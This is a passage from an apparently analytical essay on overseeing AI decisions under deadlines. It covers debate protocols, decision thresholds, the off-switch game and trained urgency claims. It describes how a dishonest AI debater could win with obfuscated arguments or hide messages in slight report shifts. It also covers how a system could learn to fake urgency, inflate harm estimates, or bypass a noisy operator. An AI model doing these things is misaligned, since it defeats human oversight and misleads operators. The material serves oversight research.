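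The verifier needs the formula because in the last round it must compute $g$ for settings with no real meaning, such as a switch in position 7,204,551. The polynomial has a value there, but an engineer couldn't say what the system would do. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) think it implausible that such methods will carry over to human judgment, since the verifier would essentially have to "read the code" behind it. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, makes some progress on this with single-prover proofs for computations that consult people or an outside database. According to Li and colleagues, these proofs work only if the computation tolerates a small fraction of wrong answers or the outside source has a suitable algebraic structure.

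### Debate and cross-examination

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system look for the mistakes. Each side attacks the weakest part of the other's case until they disagree about something small enough for a person to judge. A dispute over whether the grid will collapse might narrow to whether a particular line will overload, and then to how much current that line can carry, which the judge can look up. The paper proved that a judge working in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, provided that both sides play optimally. With only one side's supporting argument, the judge could settle only problems in NP.

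In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. Their central technique, cross-examination, works for any question that can be answered by a circuit, which is a network of simple gates that each take in two bits and put out one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows the circuit's layout, but one debater, the defender, says its final output is 0, and the other, the challenger, says it is 1.

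1. The defender writes down the value of every gate.
2. The challenger points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or to the final gate if the defender has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads which gate the challenger chose, and then the values that the defender gave for that gate and its two inputs. If the objection holds, the challenger wins. Otherwise the defender wins.

If the true output is 0, the defender can write the true value of every gate, and the challenger has no error to point to. If the true output is 1, the defender has to write a false value somewhere, because correct steps from the correct inputs would end in a 1. For example, suppose a circuit with three gates computes "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)", where a, b and d are 1 and c is 0, so the true output is 1. If the defender writes that "a AND b" is 0, the judge will see an AND gate with two 1s going in and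 a 0 coming out. If the defender gets both AND gates right and writes 0 for the OR gate, the judge will see that one of its inputs is 1.

Naming one gate out of $m$ takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and the judge reads three more for the values, so

$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2(\text{size}) + 3.$$

For a circuit of $2^{40}$ gates, the judge reads at most 43 bits. The defender writes about 1.1 trillion values, which would take a person nearly 35,000 years to read at one a second. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to what the judge has to read.

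Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same trick to the judge's own reasoning. The defender writes out every step that a judge of the full debate would have taken, and the challenger points to one of them. This shows that for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a multiple of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. The judge can't do much better, because an answer that depends on every bit of the input requires reading at least $\log_2 n$ bits. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum. If judging the full debate needs a circuit of $n^3$ gates, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

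The theorem covers only how much the judge reads, not how long the debate takes. At a billion values a second, a defender would need about eighteen minutes to write out $2^{40}$ values, but the grid operator has only four minutes.

### Where arguments about the world fall short of the theorem

The theorem requires a precisely stated question, an honest side that can find the error, and individual steps that the judge can assess. If all three conditions were met, the grid operator's job would be almost trivial.

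Engineers could make the question more precise by agreeing in advance on a simulator and asking whether it predicts a collapse from the current readings. Cross-examination could settle that, but the operator wants to know whether the grid will collapse, and the simulator may be wrong. The judge in the theorem can also read and trust any bit of the input, whereas a voltage reading may come from a broken sensor.

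Words can be ambiguous in a way that gates can't. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning suits the argument. They propose saving a copy of the debater at the time of each statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. Without this safeguard, a system could use "stable" to mean "no line is overloaded" in one part of its case and "the frequency is normal" in another. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn that a judge who sees only the final step might not notice such a shift in meaning.

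The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so it is also hard to guarantee that the honest side can find the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops that assumption, and the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how. The method treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, where some steps require judging whether a study has clear methodological flaws. The defender writes out the whole review, predicting what a person would say at each such step. The challenger then picks one step, and a person rules on it. If the review takes $T$ steps, the honest side can win with only slightly more than $T$ steps of work.

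But $T$ counts steps that people can judge. An AI system may reach its answer through shortcuts learned from vast amounts of data, and a version written in steps people can judge may be far longer. If the number of steps is squared, a million become a trillion, and an even longer version could be too much for any machine to write out.

The opponent must also try to expose the error. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that this assumption may not be realistic. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may well miss the same errors.

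To check a single step in the proof, the judge only has to know what AND does to two bits. Judging a step in an ordinary argument is harder. Barnes and Christiano mapped out one honest argument about a physics problem, in which the widest disagreement over a final step was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even at that level of confidence, doubt accumulates over a long argument. If thirty steps each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 74%.

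Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training. They worry more about systematic mistakes, such as biases that a debater could exploit. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that their safety case sketch, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic errors as a weak point of debate. For an operator who gets one urgent request, a random mistake is just as bad as a systematic one, because there are no other judgments to average it with.

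### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater can win even when the opponent knows that something is wrong. The dishonest debater makes an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

Their example uses factoring. Let $N$ be a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that $N$ isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest defender still claims that $N$ is prime, splits the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{N}$ into a thousand ranges, and states for each range that it contains no factor. The challenger knows that exactly one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If it could, it could split that range into a thousand narrower ones, identify the false statement again, and repeat until it found the smaller prime after about a hundred rounds, which would break RSA. A guess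 has less than a one in a hundred chance of hitting the right range, and that range would still contain far too many numbers to search.

The challenger can tell the judge that one of the thousand statements must be false, but a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound argument. In either case, the judge sees a long argument that one side says is probably flawed and the other says probably isn't. Checking a few steps at random hardly helps, as with the conference schedule that had a single conflict, because almost every step of the dishonest argument is correct.

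Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool anyone in practice. An honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so the failure to find one proves little. They were more worried by the physics questions they gave to human debaters, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. A debater could produce such an argument without knowing where the flaw was. The debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

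They conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can verify from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which the prover supplies a certificate and the verifier checks it with some use of chance. MA is not much more powerful than the kind of checking used for the factors of 8,051.

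An argument can be obfuscated without intent to deceive. For example, the grid system could make a mistake in its justification that neither it nor a second AI system can find.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer to this problem. An earlier version appeared in 2025, and this one followed in July 2026, after three new co-authors had found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The protocol no longer requires the challenger to locate the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward for correctly spotting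 an error in the estimator's probabilities, and a larger error earns a larger reward.

This leaves the prover with almost nothing to gain from obfuscation. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

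The main theorem has two halves, which correspond to completeness and soundness. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate and $\rho$ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. If the prover answers honestly, knows the answers to its subclaims and can break the problem down stably enough, its expected reward on almost every question is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

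$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. One that is right only 60% of the time earns at most 0.0023 plus the margin. Training that rewards the prover should therefore push it towards correct answers.

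The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but that holds only when each claim has very few subclaims. The effort grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Reducing the margin tenfold also multiplies the effort by a hundred.

The argument also has to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one wrong favourable study overturns the majority, so $\rho = 50$. In a chain of reasoning where every step must hold, $\rho$ equals the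 number of steps.

If a correct argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. Rejecting an AI system's research result may well be safe, but on the grid, rejecting a correct argument means that the network collapses. An urgent justification can easily be unstable, with a chain such as "this line will fail, then that one, and then the district's demand will bring down the rest".

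Li and colleagues, including the three researchers who had corrected the theorem, have since produced a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The defender breaks up its claim and says which subclaims are true. The challenger never has to know which subclaim is false. It can object that the breakdown is too sensitive, and the defender loses if the objection is right. If it doesn't object, it picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and they continue with that one.

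If the claim is false, each round has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of landing on another false claim, so a debate of depth $d$ exposes the defender with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, the defender says two-thirds of them are true, and the debate has three levels. Each round then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of landing on a false subclaim, so one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Running 293 debates raises that chance to at least 99%. This takes 293 human judgments, one per debate, compared with 970,299 to check the whole tree.

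This protocol's guarantee holds for each question, while the older one's held only on average over many. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues prove that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. In this example, any such method that is right 99% of the time needs around 60 judgments. The cross-examination proof requires checking only one gate because the challenger already knows where the error is. At one minute each, 293 judgments would take nearly five hours, and even 60 would take an hour.

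### Misleading with true statements

All of these protocols aim at a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can pursue another aim without endangering that verdict. In their example, a debater has to establish, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. It can choose evidence that also leads the judge to believe poor maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about or checked. Likewise, the grid system might be right that cutting off the district will prevent a collapse, but not mention that shutting down two factories would also prevent it.

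Holland and colleagues' mathematical version uses a form of debate in which the defender reports a probability in every round and the challenger can object if one is too far off. The defender shifts each report up or down by a small amount $\Delta$ to convey a hidden message. They prove that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is at least 150, the shifts barely affect who wins, but the information they carry over $T$ rounds grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ before levelling off. With the largest shift this limit allows, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 after about six million rounds. Machines might well produce a transcript that long, but nobody will read it all before a decision, so the theorem matters more for long automated debates. By contrast, choosing which true things to mention could work in a debate of five rounds.

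Holland and colleagues suggest letting the challenger object to a pattern as well as to a single report. If the defender's reports over the last $W$ rounds all lean the same way, the challenger can ask the judge to examine them together. This catches shifts down to $1/(d\sqrt{W})$, so $W$ has to exceed 256 to catch anything below the $1/(16d)$ limit. The judge then has more to check, which uses up some of the time debate was supposed to save. The method also applies only to this way of shifting numbers, so the operator would not learn about the factories from it.

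### Time, volume and comprehension

Of the three shortfalls, these results most directly address excess volume. The operator described earlier receives four hundred requests a shift, and each takes five minutes to check, for a total of more than thirty hours. If a debate reduced each request to one disputed reading that the operator could look up in thirty seconds, checking them all would take three hours and twenty minutes. Debate can also reduce the amount of human judgment needed during training, and most of the theory is about this use. People judge a limited number of debates, and the rewards teach the system to answer correctly on questions that nobody checks.

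The theory helps with a shortage of time only if most of the work happens before the emergency. The engineers must already have agreed on the question and the simulator, and the machines must finish their debate with enough of the four minutes left for a person to judge the last step. An operator who relies instead on the system's earlier training in debate is deferring to the system, perhaps with good reason. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety argument to low-stakes settings, in which a few wrong answers can't do much harm. Cutting off 200,000 people is clearly a high-stakes decision, and they say that high-stakes settings would need further guarantees that nobody yet knows how to provide.

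Comprehension improves the least, because a judge who reads 43 bits learns who is right but almost nothing about why. That may be enough for a decision if the argument breaks down into steps the judge understands, but Barnes and Christiano doubt that it always will. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time, because their confidence often comes from experience and concepts the layperson lacks. An experienced grid engineer who senses a coming collapse may be right without being able to give the duty operator an argument to check, and an AI system trained on decades of grid data could be in the same position.

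## Deciding by a deadline when the reasons cannot be checked

The grid operator has to answer when the four minutes run out, even if nobody has found a way to check the request. The operator would do better to weigh the chance that the system is right against the harm each kind of mistake would do than to refuse to act on any unchecked reasons, because refusing a true warning lets the network collapse.

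### How likely the system has to be right

Let $p$ be the probability that the system's forecast is right, and compare every outcome with refusing. Acting gains $B$ if the system is right and loses $C$ if it is wrong, so its average value is

$$pB - (1-p)C.$$

This is above zero, and acting is better than refusing, when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose a collapse would do 200 units of harm and cutting off the district would do 10. If the forecast is right, the cut prevents 200 units of harm and causes 10, so $B = 190$. If it is wrong, the cut causes 10 units of harm and prevents none, so $C = 10$. The threshold is 10/200, or 5%. An operator who thinks the system has a one in ten chance of being right should therefore approve the cut, even though nine out of ten such approvals will be needless.

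Now suppose the system requests approval to overload the region's main transformers, which would prevent the collapse but ruin equipment that takes a year to replace. If the net gain from a correct decision is still 190 but the loss from a mistake is 1,900, the threshold is 1,900/2,090, or about 91%.

Doctors have used this rule for decades to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give Pauker and Kassirer's original version as $1/(1+B/H)$. This is the same formula with $C$ replaced by $H$, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and cancer as examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to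 be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

The formula is easy to misuse by double counting. If cutting off the district would prevent only half of the collapses, $B$ falls to 90 and the threshold doubles to 10%. An operator who has lowered $B$ for this reason shouldn't also lower $p$, which would be the kind of double counting that Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about. They also allow for people who weigh harms differently. If the operator weighs harm from the cut three times as heavily as harm from a collapse, the original 5% threshold becomes 15%.

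Judges face a similar problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote that a judge who has to act on an incomplete record should minimise the harm from being mistaken. His formula is equivalent to the threshold rule. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning at trial should get the order if wrongly refusing it would do more than 1.5 times the harm of wrongly granting it.

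*Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls this kind of formula "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner conceded that judges usually can't put numbers on the factors, and offered the formula as an aid to thinking rather than a new legal standard. It seems to serve the same purpose on the grid. The operator only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below the threshold, and a rough estimate is often enough. If $C$ were 20 instead of 10, the threshold would still be below 10%.

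Who supplies the numbers matters much more. If the system persuades the operator that a collapse would do 2,000 units of harm instead of 200, the threshold for cutting off the district falls to 0.5%, and the operator should approve almost any request. People should therefore settle $B$ and $C$ before the emergency, without relying on the system's estimates.

### When a convincing argument is evidence

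The operator also needs a value for $p$ and can use a log of earlier warnings to get a starting estimate, or prior. Whether the system's argument should change that estimate depends on how often false claims come with equally convincing arguments.

Suppose the prior is 10%, and that true claims convince the operator 95% of the time and false ones 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a convincing claim is true is

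$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 10.5\%.$$

The argument has barely changed anything. If false claims convince the operator only 5% of the time, the 0.90 at the end becomes 0.05, and the answer is about 68%. The operator feels convinced in both cases, so the feeling alone doesn't show how much the argument is worth.

| | False claims convince 90% of the time | False claims convince 5% of the time |
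|---|---|---|
| Probability of truth if the argument convinces | 10.5% | 67.9% |
| Probability of truth if it doesn't | 5.3% | 0.6% |

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that a decision requires weighing costs and benefits as well as knowing a probability. For the district, where the threshold is 5%, an operator who is easily convinced should approve whether or not the argument convinces them. The argument then has no effect on the decision, even though the operator has read it and followed the rule correctly. An operator who can tell good arguments from bad ones should approve when convinced and refuse otherwise, which is meaningful oversight. For the transformers, where the threshold is 91%, both operators should refuse whether or not the argument convinces them.

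Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the method to the choice of whether to order a test. Below one probability the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above a higher one the doctor should treat without testing. The argument about the district is likewise worth reading only if it can change the decision, which requires a prior between about 0.3% and 50% with the more discerning operator, and between about 4.8% and 9.5% with the other.

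Higher stakes don't always make checking more worthwhile. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with AI agents acting on stored information, shows that when a check is imperfect, the possible loss can be so large that even a favourable result can't justify acting. In the grid case, the discerning operator reaches that point when the loss from a mistake is about 400. To approve the transformer request, an operator who initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true would need an argument that convinces 90 times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. If true claims convince 95% of the time, false ones could convince only about 1% of the time.

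### Refusing to be convinced

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defended a policy of ignoring arguments that one cannot judge. An edited version on his blog, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes his experience of reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote elaborate alternative histories of the ancient world. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped, because they were just as persuasive but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

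The cranks had shown him roughly how often false arguments convinced him, which is the number required for the Bayesian calculation. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he writes, he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and "stick with my prior." A grid company could estimate the same number for its operators by giving them both sound and unsound justifications in a drill and counting how many of the unsound ones they accept.

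Sticking with the prior can mean acting rather than refusing. If the prior is 10% and the threshold for acting is 5%, an operator who ignores the argument should still cut off the district. Alexander's policy amounts to refusal because he applies it to claims that start out very improbable.

The main objection to ignoring arguments that cannot be checked is that it also blocks true warnings. An unprecedented kind of collapse will have a low prior, so an operator who ignores such arguments will refuse to act on the first correct warning about it, however good the reasoning. Alexander more or less grants this. He says people who never learn to ignore such arguments are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

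Society can accommodate both types, because a few people can investigate strange ideas while everyone else waits. The operator on duty is alone and has four minutes, but can ignore the argument and still use other evidence. Suppose the frequency meter shows a certain dip before 90% of real collapses and in 10% of cases where no collapse is coming. Seeing that dip would raise the probability of a collapse from 10% to 50%, provided the system can't influence the meter. The dip is much stronger evidence than an argument that would convince the operator whether or not a collapse was coming.

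### The off-switch game

So far, the system has asked for permission and waited for an answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a robot and a human to study whether a machine that is trying to help would have any reason to do so.

1. The robot has an action in mind that is worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.
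2. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, switch itself off, which yields zero, or propose the action and wait.
3. If the robot waits, the human either allows the action, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields zero.

The robot's aim is to get the best result for the human. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting lets the good actions through and filters out the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains

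$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Suppose the grid system assigns a 90% chance that cutting off the district is worth 190 and a 10% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 170 on average. Waiting for a rational operator is worth 171 on average, because the operator will stop the cut if it is a mistake.

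That is a small advantage, and it soon disappears if the operator makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means noisier judgment. At $\beta = 0$ the human is always right, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches a coin flip. Mistakes are most common when little is at stake. With the grid numbers, the formula gives these results.

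| Noise ($\beta$) | Operator allows a good cut | Operator allows a bad cut | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 171 | 170 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 27% | 170.7 | 170 |
| 100 | 87% | 48% | 148.3 | 170 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 85 | 170 |

A helpful system starts to do better by bypassing the operator somewhere between $\beta = 33$ and $\beta = 34$. If the operator's answer is unrelated to whether the proposal is good, waiting is never better than the best other option. Meaningful oversight therefore affects the machine's incentives as well as the quality of the decision.

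For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{the human overrules the robot}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's answer depends on the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of the second term being larger is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. An operator with four minutes to judge a two-day argument is close to the toddler's position.

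Making the robot less certain helps only up to a point. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking the human and be too inefficient to be useful. Artificial doubt also lowers the value of the robot's decisions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

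The game assumes that the human knows whatever the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an AI assistant is about to run a program that deletes files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the program is written for. If the versions match, running the program has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. The old program fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1, while the new program crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5. All four combinations of program and system are equally likely.

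If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking the human, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never defers to the human. An operator who sees only a subset of the system's data is in this position. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers, but four minutes is far too short to convey that much. Sending a little more isn't guaranteed to help either, since in some of their examples the AI defers less often when it can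 send one more message.

These results are about AI systems that share our goals, but oversight exists partly because we can't be sure that a given system does. An operator who knows less than the system may still be right to insist on a veto if the system's goals are in doubt.

### Obedience and asking for help

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of robot that receive orders from a person. A blindly obedient robot follows every order. The other kind uses the orders as evidence about what the person wants and takes the action that seems best on that evidence. If its model is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot. The best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person never gives a mistaken order.

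But the robot's model of the person may be wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model that lacked some of the features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than if it had always obeyed. A grid system could make the error caused by missing features if it had no information about patients on ventilators at home. If the operator refused to cut off the district because of those patients, the system would treat the refusal as a mistake.

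Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from a robot's model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order, but it also fits its model to each order separately and checks whether it would have followed that order. It should nearly always agree, because it is using no other evidence about the person. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

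That advice establishes who has the final say, but it doesn't help the operator decide. An obedient system will carry out a refusal whether or not refusing is the right decision.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) examines when an AI should ask a human for help. At each step, the AI either acts ("play") or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. They choose simultaneously because people can't watch every step. The human can change the action only if the AI asks while the human is overseeing it.

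Under their main theorem, the human can't be worse off if the AI benefits from acting instead of asking. The theorem requires a game in which both players' incentives follow a single shared quantity and the human doesn't benefit simply from being asked. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, but then the result is almost true by definition. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step, the human may lose as much as $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee is weak because the loss may be as large as $400\kappa$.

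Overman and Bayati also trained pairs of AI models to play the game on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Both players lost points for unsafe actions and for unnecessary oversight. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. This is encouraging evidence that a system can learn when to ask. But a language model played the human overseer, and the tasks guaranteed that asking and overseeing together would avoid the danger. The grid operator has no such guarantee, because an operator who is asked at the right moment may still lack the time or knowledge to answer well.

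### How a system could learn to claim urgency

An operator who approves urgent requests without checking them may also train the system to make more of them. Suppose training gives the system one point for each approval. The operator checks ordinary requests and rejects the bad ones, but approves 95% of urgent requests unchecked. A bad proposal then scores nothing if the system presents it as ordinary and 0.95 points on average if it presents it as urgent. Training reinforces whatever scores points, so the system will tend to claim urgency more often. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since the system may simply produce forecasts with ever shorter deadlines because people approved those.

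This prediction is based on how such training works, and the closest evidence concerns a different behaviour. Lang and colleagues, cited by Garber and colleagues, showed that an AI system trained on ratings from people who see only part of what happened can learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. A false deadline would be another flaw that the raters can't see.

Checking the system's claims against known facts may not reveal a lie. In an example from *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer knows that 40% of a population needs treatment and asks an AI system how that need relates to some other characteristic. The system can give a false answer that is consistent with the 40% figure, so the designer can't detect the lie. A false forecast of collapse could similarly fit every meter reading the operator has.

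False alarms also make true ones less useful. Suppose that at first 10 out of 100 urgent requests are genuine. If the system learns to add 300 false ones, the genuine share falls to 2.5%, which is below the 5% threshold for cutting off the district. An operator with no other evidence should then refuse all 400, including the 10 genuine ones.

One remedy is to check urgent requests afterwards, when it no longer matters that checking takes two days. If engineers audit one request in ten, the penalty for a false claim of urgency must exceed 9.5 points to outweigh, on average, the 0.95 points the system gains from it. The engineers can't judge the claim by the outcome, because if the operator cut off the district and the grid stayed up, the warning may have been right or there may never have been any danger. They have to examine the argument itself or rerun the situation in a simulator.

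### Actions that buy time to check

The operator may have a third option besides approving and refusing, which is to do something reversible that postpones the deadline. Let $h$ be the cost of this holding action, and suppose that it prevents the collapse until engineers finish a reliable check. The operator then carries out the main action only if the system was right, so the average value of holding is $pB - h$. This is better than both refusing and acting at once if

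$$h < \min\{\,pB,\; (1-p)C\,\}.$$

The right-hand side equals the robot's gain from waiting for a rational human in the off-switch game. Holding means accepting the losses from delay so that a competent judge can decide.

Holding helps most with the transformers. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being right, and that cutting off the district, at a loss of 10, would keep the grid running while engineers check whether they need to sacrifice the transformers. On average, acting at once is worth −855, refusing is worth 0, and holding is worth 85. Even if the chance of being right is only 10%, holding is still worth 9. If the chance is 50% but the hold has a one in five chance of failing before the check is complete, holding is worth 66, still far more than acting at once or refusing.

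In the original request, the cut already does little harm and is mostly reversible, so a holding action would gain less. At a probability of 10%, a holding action is worthwhile only if it costs less than 9. Paying factories to reduce their demand might qualify. At a cost of 3, it would be worth 16 on average, compared with 10 for cutting off the district at once.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for automating decisions in software security, ranks reversibility as the most important property of an action because it "converts an error into a cost". A preliminary injunction does something similar by preserving the situation until trial. In Posner's case, the plaintiff also had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the defendant if the order was wrong. But the order tied the defendant, a nearly bankrupt manufacturer, to its distributor for another year, and Posner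 counted the risk of pushing the manufacturer into bankruptcy as a real harm.

Economists have a related argument for delay. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises work by Arrow and Fisher, who showed that keeping the ability to change course has value in itself when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Dixit and Pindyck later compared making such a decision to using up a financial option, a loss that should raise the threshold for acting. Their argument applies when the decision-maker can choose the timing, and a holding action restores that choice when a deadline has removed it. *Metis AI* also claims that systems designed to maximise expected utility will commit too early. They may do so if their designers leave out the option of waiting, but the calculation above maximises expected value and still favours holding.

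Sometimes no useful holding action exists. A temporary measure may not last long enough. If each one lasts half an hour, sixteen hours of checking requires 32 in a row. At a loss of one unit each, the total loss would be 32 units, more than the 19 that holding is worth for the transformers at a probability of 10%. The first half-hour may still be worthwhile if a telephone call to the neighbouring grid could settle the matter. A temporary measure may also do permanent harm, as it would to a patient whose ventilator battery runs out. And extra time is of little use if nobody would understand the argument even after two days.

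A hold can also serve a misaligned system's goal, for example if half an hour without power would disable the equipment that monitors it. People therefore need to choose the holding actions before the emergency, rather than accept whatever compromise the system offers. A false claim of urgency then leads only to a short delay and a check, so training is less likely to reinforce it.

If the deadline cannot be postponed, the operator has to fall back on the threshold rule, using the system's record and any independent readings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rules out approving each action individually when a competent person could not review it before the deadline, so the company has to decide in advance whether the system may take that action.

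## Experiments with weaker judges and stronger systems

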